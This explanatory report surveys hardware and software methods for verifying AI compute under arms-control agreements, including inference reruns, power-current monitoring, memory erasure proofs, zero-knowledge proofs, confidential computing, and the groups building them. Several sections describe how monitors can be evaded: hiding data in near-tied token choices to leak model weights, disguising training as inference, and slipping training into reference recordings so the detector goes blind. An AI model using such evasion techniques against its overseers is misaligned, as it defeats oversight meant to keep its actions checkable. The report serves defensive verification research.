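Rounding is harder to reproduce, as it was in replays of training runs, because it depends on the order in which the chips add numbers. With three significant digits,

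(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

In the first sum, 100.4 rounds down to 100 twice. In the second, 100.8 rounds up to 101. A model performs billions of such additions, and several things affect their order:

- **Batching:** A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the software divides up the calculation, so a busy server may round differently from a quiet one.
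- **Chip type:** Different generations of chip add different numbers of products in one step. They also approximate some functions, such as square roots, in slightly different ways.
- **Software:** A new version of a mathematical library may divide up the same calculation differently.

The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, the rerun may pick a different one, and everything after it can change. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave a 235-billion-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers.

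### Checking answers despite rounding differences

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates the rounding differences that occur even when the work is done honestly. The verifier feeds the request and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next. An early difference therefore does not disrupt the rest of the comparison. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the chips can process all the positions at once.

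The method uses a common way of choosing tokens at random. For each possible token *i*, the software computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score, gᵢ is a random number determined by the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. The software picks the token with the highest z. The verifier knows the seed and can compute the same values, so it can measure how far the recorded token falls short of its own choice:

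δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(recorded token).

If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. As an invented example, suppose the verifier's choice has a z of 12.40 and the recorded token has 12.38. Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, but if the recorded token had a z of 9.10, the gap of 3.30 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on trusted chips.

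Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They also tested whether the method could detect 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. From 300 tokens of output, it separated quantized runs from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

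They also tried using the wrong seed, storing intermediate results less precisely, and setting the temperature to 1.1 when the operator had declared 1.0. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect each change reliably in Llama. The small temperature change was harder to detect in Qwen when the verifier had to accept honest results from both A100 and H200 chips, because allowing for both widened the range of normal variation. When both sides used H200s, detection worked about as well for Qwen as for Llama.

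In a second version of the method, the prover also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, the intermediate values inside the model. This version needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization. But matching activations show only that the model could have processed the text. A dishonest prover could write any text, run it through the model and record genuine activations. A treaty verifier therefore needs the check on token choice as well.

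The test is also useful outside arms control, because customers want to know whether a company is running the model they paid for. If the model is openly available, they can already check by asking it questions at temperature zero and comparing the answers with those from their own copy. The quantization result is strong evidence that the method can catch an operator who takes shortcuts on every answer, but if a state falsifies only a few records, the sample may miss them.

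### Limiting what answers can conceal

A tolerance for rounding also lets a dishonest operator choose between tokens that are nearly tied, and a pattern in those choices could carry a message inside ordinary-looking text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker who controls a server could steal a model this way, sending out the weights bit by bit in answers to users. A state could use the same channel to send out the results of undeclared work without a treaty verifier noticing.

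Their method uses the shared seed to estimate how likely each recorded token is to come from an honest run. They tested four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hidden information that could escape detection fell below 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum, which slows an attacker more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

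The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates. Its abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or one in 100, but its list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The second matches the figure cited in the June paper by Cankaya and co-authors. With millions of checks, the difference would determine whether investigators could follow up every alarm.

Slowing a leak protects a company if the stolen model is out of date by the time the thief has all of it. The results of a secret job may be much smaller than a model, so a treaty may need a stricter limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* warns that the remaining leakage would still add up to a great deal across a very large cluster, and ranks it as by far the largest gap in traffic recording. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*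 (October 2026).

### Reproducing every rounding error

If the verifier could predict the rounding exactly, it would not need a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, investigated whether this is possible with ordinary software on Nvidia chips. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results, even on different A100 cards from two cloud companies. Batch size affected an answer's rounding, but the content of the other requests in the batch did not.

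The prover would have to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format in use;
- how the operator divided the model among chips;
- the versions of all relevant software;
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step. If the prover lies about something that affects the rounding, the rerun will not match the original. The small rounding errors that made reruns unreliable are therefore evidence of how the prover ran the model.

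The exceptions were some routines for heavily compressed weights, where parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, and that order varies from run to run. Using a different routine for the same compressed model removed the problem.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so that the verifier would not need the same chips as the prover. The tests used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-weight model. For one of the two main parts of the model's layers, the program exactly reproduced the results of A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips when the chips used CUTLASS, an open-source Nvidia library. For the other part, attention, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It also reproduced complete runs through the model on the A100, though only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

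The program did less well with cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library, which is the usual choice. On the H100, its results matched at 250 tokens and above, but at 100 tokens 37.9 per cent of the values in one step differed because cuBLAS had switched to a proprietary routine. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of today's leading models. Cankaya found no operation in one such model that the program could not already imitate, but has not tested an extended version. Training and other companies' chips are also untested.

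Exact reruns can detect differences that approximate ones miss. When Cankaya compared results from A100 and H100 chips without correcting for the hardware, the results from two formats for compressed weights differed by more than 20 times the normal variation between the chips. The effect of changing the batch size was indistinguishable from that variation. A verifier would therefore need the same type of chip, or an exact imitation of it, to check whether a server handled more requests than its operator declared.

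A prover could also use software that rounds the same way for every batch size, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does for its V4 models. That makes reruns simpler, but the rounding then no longer reveals how many requests the server was handling. States might have to require software whose rounding varies with batch size.

The amount of computing needed looks manageable. Cankaya calculates that rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would keep about three modern server processors busy for a day. Imitating the chips' rounding would take at least ten times as much computing. Checking 3,200 requests would very probably expose a prover who falsified 0.1 per cent of its records.

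These tests make exact verification plausible for inference, but they come from one researcher, who also designed the system that relies on their results. The code is public, so others can repeat them. A test on a large mixture-of-experts model serving real users would be much stronger evidence.

### What the design leaves out

Traffic recording works only if the prover cannot communicate with its chips in any other way. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to monitor who enters the building, what they touch and whether the servers give off suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya expects that engineers can reduce such hidden communication to a very low rate but not eliminate it. Nobody has yet shown how to add this protection cheaply to a large data centre. The working paper also leaves open how to install the taps securely and supply them with power.

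A tap on the outer cable records only what enters and leaves, so an undeclared job could still run inside. The taps are meant to stop its results from getting out, but a short result may be valuable and hard to spot. The verifier therefore also needs evidence of how busy the chips were.

Training is harder to record than inference. A few hundred chips can run a model by themselves, so only the cables around that group need taps. Training may involve the whole cluster, and the groups exchange far more data with one another. Some training software also adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although some leading developers already prefer alternatives.

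A successful rerun does not show that the work was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list is straightforward, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone run an influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI models could make such judgements inside the verification cluster. They would have to resist text written to mislead them and avoid making too many false accusations. Keeping the recorded traffic would at least let the verifier recheck old cases with better software.

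The design's largest omission is data centres that the verifier does not know about. A reader of the working paper objected that the two sides would need, at a minimum, a chip-tracking method that both trust. Otherwise a government and its companies could work together at a secret site with no taps. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but treated it as outside the scope of the design, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

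That reply is fair for a paper about known clusters, and states would certainly have to agree to open their chip factories and sales records. But political agreement would not by itself locate the chips already in circulation, and the locations of most of them are not publicly known.

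## 2026: power readings, memory tests, cryptographic proofs and protected chips

Taps and reruns can show what entered and left a cluster and whether the declared model produced the output, but they give little evidence of what else the chips did. Methods that might provide that evidence were a main subject of the Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 alongside IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended.

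### The workshop's list of questions

The organisers' programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), includes a list of research questions that works as an agenda. It has five groups:

- Confidential analysis: How can outsiders test a developer's weights or logs without learning their contents? How can engineers make such a system fail visibly instead of leaking unnoticed?
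- Trustworthy hardware: If the verifier distrusts the operator, how few components does it still have to trust? How can designers make tampering detectable, or at least expensive?
- Training and measurement: How can a verifier confirm that a developer has reported all its large training runs? Which signals, such as timing, power or network traffic, are hard to fake? What would make cryptographic proofs fast enough for modern models?
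- Inference: How can a user confirm that the system in service is the one that evaluators tested? How much can someone learn about a change to a model just by asking it questions?
- Testing the checks themselves: How should researchers attack these methods, and what shared data and benchmarks do they need? How can a verifier tell a harmless optimisation from an attempt to cheat?

The list sets out open problems but does not rank them or say which claims matter most. The adversaries it considers range from a rogue employee to an operator who controls the whole data centre. Its last group of questions addresses a weakness of the earlier power studies, in which nobody had tried to fool the classifier.

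According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the hosts' account of the day, participants paid particular attention to proving which version of a model is running. Current methods seem able to do this, and companies have commercial reasons to want it. Ruling out other work on the same chips is harder. Power readings and memory tests address that problem most directly.

### Telling training from inference by electric current

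*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) reports an experiment on one Nvidia H200 chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the chip's power cables. The probe senses the magnetic field of the current, so the chip's owner cannot falsify the reading through software. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models (4 to 21 billion weights) and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip.

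Training repeats three phases. A forward pass computes the model's output, a backward pass works out how each weight should change, and an update changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. The update is the easiest phase to recognise, because the chip mostly moves data to and from memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw dips. A classifier used such patterns to sort the power traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

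Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. One disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The ranges in the table reflect differences between models.

| Disguise | Detection by a classifier with no examples of disguised training | Detection after examples of the other three disguises |
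|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing in decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that looks for the dip during the update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would work against new disguises.

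The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run would take about 3.3 times as long, whereas Scher and Thiergart wanted evasion to slow training more than 100-fold. A state might well accept the delay, so the method depends on detecting the disguise.

Chips also report their power use and temperature through built-in software. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a June 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari that used these readings to detect training. The method's average accuracy across 20 kinds of evasion was 98.2 per cent, but detection fell to 42.6 per cent in the hardest case, again a mixture of LoRA and inference. Built-in readings need no extra equipment, but an operator who controls the software could replay old ones while the chip does something else. A separate probe avoids this problem, although the verifier needs physical access and probably has to monitor the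 site continuously.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier has to recognise training however it is disguised. Scher and Thiergart had instead suggested recording permitted jobs and flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this idea, also on one H200, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026).

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million weights. The runs fell into four classes:

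- declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle;
- undisguised training;
- disguised training, which alternated with inference, ran beside it as a second process, or had altered timing or power use;
- computing unrelated to AI.

The detector was trained only on recordings of declared work. It scores each five-second window by how unusual it looks compared with that work. The threshold is the score that 95 per cent of windows in a separate set of recordings stay below. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

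The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in every type of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is impressive for one chip, but a cluster of 10,000 chips with the same rate would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, and the chip was generating answers for less than half an hour of the test. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a verifier could wait for many of them to raise alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

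The method's main weakness is that it depends on the original recordings. A verifier would notice some mistakes in them immediately. For example, when Kimpson included only the generation of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

Training during the recordings can disable the monitor without any such warning. The threshold came from 340 windows of declared work and lay below the highest 5 per cent of scores. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, only 90 seconds' worth, which made up just over 5 per cent of the new total. This raised the threshold to the level of the training windows' scores. Detection of one run hidden beside inference fell from 100 per cent to zero, and the monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work.

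A verifier could test the monitor by running known training, but that training has to resemble the hidden work. Undisguised training would not expose this fault, because it scores higher and the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of it. The verifier also has to make sure that nobody trains a model while the original recordings are being made, which probably means inspecting the code then.

The recordings must also cover several days, because in a smaller check, a reference recorded on a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days.

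An alarm means only that the chip's current does not look like the current the declared work would produce. Undeclared computing unrelated to AI, for example, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

Classifiers from one study may also fail on another's workloads. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp. One labelled all the prompt-reading as training, and the other missed every window of a run hidden beside inference. They failed even though both teams used the same type of chip, so the 97 per cent figure does not show how well the method would work in a data centre with different software.

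Neither team tested against an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until the detector misses it. Both released their recordings, which other researchers can use to develop such attacks. The releases also meet one of the needs on the AViD list.

Kimpson also summarises two papers from October 2026, written with Baker and Graham. One found that a monitor could use simulated power data for a whole data centre to detect training hidden in declared inference. The other found that power readings put a much tighter limit on hidden computing if the verifier can rerun the declared work. A rerun shows roughly how much power that work needed, so less of the total remains unexplained.

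### Why a coarse signal can suit rivals

A power probe records all of a chip's activity as one fluctuating signal, so it is poor at identifying a particular model. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this coarseness can be an advantage between states that fear leaking valuable information.

More detailed signals can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's architecture and weights from physical traces. Distinguishing training from inference requires much less detail. The probe took 10 million samples per second, but keeping only one in 256, or about 39,000 per second, hardly affected the classifier. Two states could therefore agree on a filter that removes the fine detail before the verifier receives the signal. They would still need to find out what a rival could learn from the filtered signal.

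The verifier has to trust its probe and be sure nobody has bypassed it, for example with a hidden power supply. The prover has to trust that the probe records no more than the two sides agreed to.

### Filling a chip's memory

A chip needs memory to hold a model's weights, and training takes several times more memory than inference. A verifier can therefore limit what a chip can do by making its owner fill most of the memory with random data.

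Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and the verifier's data takes up 60. At two bytes per weight, the remaining 20 gigabytes can hold a model with 10 billion weights for inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because it also stores gradients and running averages. The chip could therefore train a model with at most about 1.25 billion weights, even ignoring the memory needed for intermediate results.

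*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to confirm that the random data is still in the chip's fast memory. At unpredictable moments, the verifier sends fresh random numbers, and the chip must combine them with the stored data and return the result. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory, the chip must fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. When the chip also ran a 72-billion-weight model, some of the data no longer fitted in fast memory, and the answer came noticeably later.

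The test does not require the verifier to trust the chip, its software or its maker. But Monfared and colleagues allow an identical chip elsewhere to store the data and answer instead. A treaty verifier could not allow that, because a state might use a spare chip to pass the test while the declared chip trained a model. The researchers also leave error rates and formal thresholds for later work.

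A limit on each chip also does not automatically limit a cluster. If 1,000 chips each have 20 gigabytes free, together they have 20 terabytes, which by the same calculation is enough to train a model with 1.25 trillion weights. Leaving less memory free would help, but legitimate work needs memory too. The test therefore suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips in normal use.

### Proving that memory is empty

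A verifier can instead ask the prover to erase everything from time to time. In an account of Amodo's experiments, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes a proof of memory erasure that works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, the seed.
2. The prover uses a long series of hash calculations to turn the seed into enough data to fill the whole memory.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a very short deadline.
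4. If the prover has kept something else at one of those locations, it has to recalculate the missing value, which takes longer than the deadline allows.

The method is secure if

q < γ,

where q is the number of hashes the prover can calculate before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it needs to recover a missing value. Amodo's processor calculated 40.9 million hashes per second, so with a deadline of one millisecond, q is 40,900. Amodo set γ to 65,536.

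If a prover secretly keeps a 14-gigabyte model in a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, 17.5 per cent of the locations will hold the wrong data. Twenty random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.825²⁰, or about 98 per cent. If the prover hid only 0.8 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the memory, the verifier would again need about 300 checks.

Amodo tried the complete method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and erased more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. From tests on server hardware, it estimates that erasing one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting the disks. Filling one terabyte of disk took about an hour and 35 minutes. Erasing a tray with 15 terabytes of disks could take over 24 hours, because disks slow down during long writes.

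An erasure shows only what the memory held at that moment, but regular erasures make hidden training much harder. If a cluster erases its memory every week, a secret training run loses its progress each time unless the operator can get a copy out. A weekly erasure takes up 0.4 per cent of the cluster's working time if it lasts 43 minutes, compared with 14 per cent if it lasts a day.

The prover has to erase every device at once, or it can move the secret data from one to another. Network taps are also needed to catch copies leaving the cluster. Some memory must keep the software that performs the erasure, which samdorey expects to take up less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). If each of 1,000 trays kept that much, together they could hold a model of about 500 billion weights at two bytes each, so a verifier would have to inspect this memory too.

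### Proving a computation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular set of weights produced an output. Unlike a rerun, it does not require the prover to hand its model to a shared verification cluster. The verifier must trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not any chip maker.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe three common building blocks:

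- A commitment fixes the weights in advance.
- The sumcheck protocol verifies the large sums that make up most of a model's calculations. The verifier sends a random challenge in each round, and a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds, so a million terms take about 20.
- A lookup argument covers operations that are awkward to write as sums, by showing that every input and output the model used appears in an agreed table.

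The verifier often needs only seconds or less, but the prover has to account for every intermediate value and use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for. Proving one LoRA training step for a 7-billion-weight model took about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the software processed one layer at a time.

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues compared the resources needed for proofs with those needed for the computation itself, both on Nvidia A100 chips. All the figures in the table are for models with 7 billion weights.

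| Computation | Time to produce the proof | Compared with plain computation |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, one layer, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 341 times as long |
| Inference, one layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 249 times as long |
| LoRA training, one step, 64 tokens | 38 seconds | About 5,000 times as long |
| LoRA training, one step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | About 11,100 times as long |

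The inference model has 32 layers, so a proof for one pass through 2,048 tokens would take about 25 minutes. Reported speeds for other systems vary widely. zkGPT, from 2025, needed 21.8 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The company Attestable claims on its blog to reach 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100, which would be fast enough for a chatbot. Xia and colleagues point out that this figure has not been peer reviewed.

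If a proof takes 250 times as much computation as plain inference, proving a day's work by one chip would occupy a similar chip for 250 days. A verifier could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, provided the prover had committed to all the requests beforehand. Proving one request in 10,000 would add about 2.5 per cent to the total computation. Rerunning the same sample would take far less computation than proving it, so proofs are most attractive where a prover refuses to put its weights in a shared cluster.

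A verifier can infer too much from a valid proof. Xia and colleagues cite research showing that a provider can choose the weights of an apparently large model so that it does no more than a much smaller one, and the proof will still be valid. The proof software can also contain errors. In one version of a proof system they tested, changing the weights did not invalidate the proof, because the code failed to link the proof to the weights.

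Even a perfect proof covers only the computation it describes, and doesn't rule out other work on the same chips before or afterwards. Participants at AViD discussed proofs of how much computing a training run used. These would be more useful for a treaty, but they are probably further away, because proving even small training steps takes a lot of computing.

### Chips that report what they are running

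Confidential computing is much faster because it relies on the chip instead of a mathematical proof. Through attestation, the chip's protected area reports what code it is running. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk from May 2025, distinguishes this from the simpler check that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates.

In Nvidia's system, the AI chip and the server's main processor each produce a signed report of their configuration and software. An Nvidia service compares the reports with a list of approved values. If they match, the owner can release secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, to the protected area. The check usually happens once, when the system starts, so it does not slow individual requests.

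The overhead can be modest even for training. Xia and colleagues cite a scheme that commits to intermediate results during training and later reruns a sample of them in protected hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison (2025) put the overhead of certificates that record an AI system's data, code and location at 10 per cent. Morrison works for EQTYLab, which sells the software, so this is the company's own figure.

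A verifier trusts a chip's signed report because the manufacturer vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's own signing keys could therefore certify chips that don't exist, and anyone who extracted the key from a real chip could use it to sign false reports. If China were checking American clusters of Nvidia chips, it would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the US government would help to deceive it.

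The problem is worse when a state keeps the chips in its own buildings, because it can physically access them. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on Intel's and AMD's protected areas, and a low-cost attack on Nvidia's. Nvidia explicitly states that its system is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. The AViD hosts conclude that reports from trusted hardware are probably not enough by themselves when a hostile state runs the data centre. They add that current systems are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

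A tamper-proof enclosure, like the one in the FlexHEG design, could make physical attacks harder. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, proposes an enclosed AI chip that can only run models, with no commands for copying the weights out. It argues that protection against the most capable attackers would have to exceed FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic equipment, and include defences against attacks that use power draw or electromagnetic signals.

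Such defences could conflict with power monitoring. An enclosure that hides a chip's activity from a spy measuring its current may also hide it from the verifier's probe, so engineers would have to design the enclosure and probe together. An enclosure also doesn't protect against flaws that the manufacturer built into the chip. Speakers at AViD again called for open hardware designs and suggested detecting tampering from changes in a chip's physical properties.

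### Which claims each method can support

None of the four methods can find an undeclared cluster. For a cluster that the verifier knows about, they support different claims.

| Claim | Power readings | Memory tests | Zero-knowledge proofs | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular model produced this output | No | No | Yes, for the weights the prover committed to | Yes, if the chip and the manufacturer's keys are secure |
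| A training run followed the declared steps | No | No | Yes in principle, but thousands of times slower than training | Yes, on the same condition |
| The chips did no training | Yes in tests on single chips, but new disguises may work | Partly: they limit the size of model that fits in memory | No | Only for code in the protected area |
| The chips did no undeclared work | Possibly, if the recordings of declared work are complete and honest | Partly: erasure limits what hidden work can carry forward | No | Only if nothing can run outside the protected area |

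## The organisations and what each works on

In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (TIME, August 2026), Perrigo profiled the engineers behind these methods and called them a small group. Think tanks, universities and government bodies also contribute, but most of them do other work too, and the size of their verification teams is mostly unknown.

One way to compare the organisations is by which of RAND's four subgoals their projects address. Subgoal 1A is to confirm that a state did the work it declared, and 1B is to confirm that this work follows the rules. Subgoal 2A is to rule out other large-scale work on declared clusters, and 2B is to rule out undeclared clusters. Most organisations don't describe their projects in these terms, so matching a project to a subgoal takes some judgement.

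### Building and testing equipment

Amodo is a hardware engineering company with offices in Sheffield and London, co-founded by Thomas Milton. According to its job advertisement, the company wants to ensure that verification mechanisms get built, even if others build the final versions. It therefore develops prototypes and advises governments and AI developers that might use them.

Amodo's main verification project is a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, the method that reruns a model's answers and tolerates small rounding differences. Researchers had previously studied the two separately, and combining them creates new ways to fail. The verifier has to find and reassemble the packets that belong to a request, obtain the right seed and settings, and rerun the right model. It must also account for traffic that is neither a request nor an answer, such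 as software updates. A pilot could measure how much traffic remains unexplained, which the designers of the taps could only estimate.

In 2026, Amodo described the pilot as work in progress and gave no results. Even a successful test on one rack would not show how the system handles traffic between racks during a large training run. The company has separate projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wipes. Published measurements of memory wipes already exist for a Raspberry Pi and some server hardware. The pilot mainly serves subgoal 1A, while memory wipes and power analysis serve 2A.

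Lucid Computing, a start-up that Kristian Rönn co-founded, provides places to test verification equipment. Its larger project is inside a government-funded research institute in Europe that runs computing clusters for domestic users. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists four parts:

- **An operating cluster:** The cluster runs real jobs, and its operator has agreed to let verification equipment handle live traffic.
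- **An evidence plane:** This is a set of hardware-based mechanisms that researchers can combine to check a particular claim.
- **An independent red team:** The host institute decides how to attack the equipment, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance.
- **A publication protocol:** The parties agree on the rules for publishing results before testing begins.

The testbed uses servers with H100 chips, and the red team is supposed to publish negative findings too. This arrangement addresses a weakness of earlier experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, devised their own ways to disguise training and then wrote a rule that caught the hardest one. Lucid's engineers cannot adjust their equipment to attacks they haven't seen, and an agreement on publication makes it harder to withhold a bad result.

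The red team is still a weaker adversary than a state that wants to cheat. It probably cannot draw on an intelligence agency's secret knowledge of chip flaws, and its budget is unknown. If it defeats a mechanism, that is strong evidence against the mechanism, but a better-equipped attacker might succeed where it fails. It is not known whether the red team has broken anything yet.

Either pilot could also measure the rate of false alarms during ordinary work, which the field badly needs to know. If 3,000 honest requests pass without a false alarm, the verifier can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million such requests. A short demonstration could therefore prove that the equipment works without establishing whether false alarms would be rare enough for two rival governments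 to accept it.

Lucid also has a cage (a locked area in a shared data centre) in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide* offers free access to the cage to qualified researchers who commit to publishing their findings. The cage has one cabinet with fibre connections to Lucid's research equipment, but Lucid does not guarantee that AI chips will be available. Researchers can learn there where a sensor fits or how maintenance might disturb it, but they could compare training with inference only if someone provided the chips.

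The company's research interests extend beyond these two sites. *Lucid Computing*, a notice from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, suggests projects on attacking confidential computing with physical access to the machine and on proving a chip's location and identity. Location checks could help with subgoal 2B by revealing that chips have left a declared site.

TamperSec, a for-profit company registered in Delaware, makes enclosures for AI hardware. Jonathan Happel has worked on it full-time since September 2024, at first in Germany. The incubator Catalyze Impact took TamperSec into its winter 2024/25 programme and lists the company's other supporters as Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Entrepreneur First.

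TamperSec is developing an enclosure that fits onto servers already in use. It is designed to detect alterations as small as a few nanometres and respond by deleting the secret key that the hardware uses to sign its reports. The FlexHEG design relies on the same response. By early 2025 the company had built two versions, and it planned to have outsiders attack the enclosure and to bring a finished product to market that year. It was seeking up to $1.5 million for this work and another $500,000 for a way to let buyers query the results of outside security tests without learning how to repeat the attacks.

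TamperSec staff attended the Berkeley workshop in 2026. It is not known whether the box has reached the market or survived an outside attack. An enclosure protects the devices that check claims, mainly for subgoals 1A and 2A, but does not check any claims itself.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has developed open-source privacy software since 2017. *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a method for confidential audits that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented at the workshop in May 2026. The method lets an auditor test a model without the developer handing it over and without the auditor revealing the test questions, which may be classified. This serves subgoal 1B, since an agreement may require models to pass a test before use. OpenMined's demonstration with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic is further along than most work in the field, although the participants were cooperating and did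 not have to withstand an attack by a state.

EQTYLab sells software that issues certificates for an AI system's data, code and location. These certificates could serve subgoal 1A for a customer who trusts the chip's protected area, but it is unknown how well they would withstand a hostile operator.

At AViD, two other companies presented work on the limits of confidential computing. Amean Asad of Confidential AI discussed how to run the largest models, whose weights do not fit in current protected systems. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots, a company better known for research on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, discussed open hardware designs that outsiders could inspect for flaws.

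### Research institutes and think tanks

RAND is a nonprofit founded in 1948 and funded mainly by US government contracts. Its published work on AI verification began with designs for chips in 2024 and expanded to the four subgoals and six layers described in the 2025 working paper. By May 2026 RAND was also hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes.

Its researchers concentrate on known clusters. At AViD, Anjay Friedman discussed how to log a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that a verifier can later rerun a sample. Mauricio Baker proposed using memory tests or proofs of erasure as the basis for a whole verification system. This would avoid the cost of replacing data centre hardware and give a suspicious operator less new equipment to worry about.

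MIRI is a donor-funded nonprofit founded in 2000. Its Technical Governance Team published its overview of verification in November 2024. The team supports much stricter limits on AI than most of the other organisations here do, and it wrote the draft treaty that would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100 chips.

MIRI's main engineering work on verification in 2026 is Cankaya's design, which combines taps, reruns and a guarded verification cluster. Zero-knowledge proofs are a second option for examining the evidence, if they mature and prove to be a better choice. The design covers 1A, 1B and 2A, but treats the search for undeclared clusters as a separate problem.

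MIRI and RAND researchers also work together. Baker and Friedman made substantial contributions to a research note by Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. The note estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, and that optical taps on its internal connections would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. Because there is so much internal traffic, the verifier would probably have to record a random sample of it and expand the system in stages.

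The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research programme at the University of Oxford. Its 2025 report by Harack and colleagues covers both equipment and political choices, such as which stages of AI production to govern and how certain a verifier must be that the other side is complying. In 2026 the initiative published *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the paper on recording a cluster's traffic, which Cankaya also co-authored.

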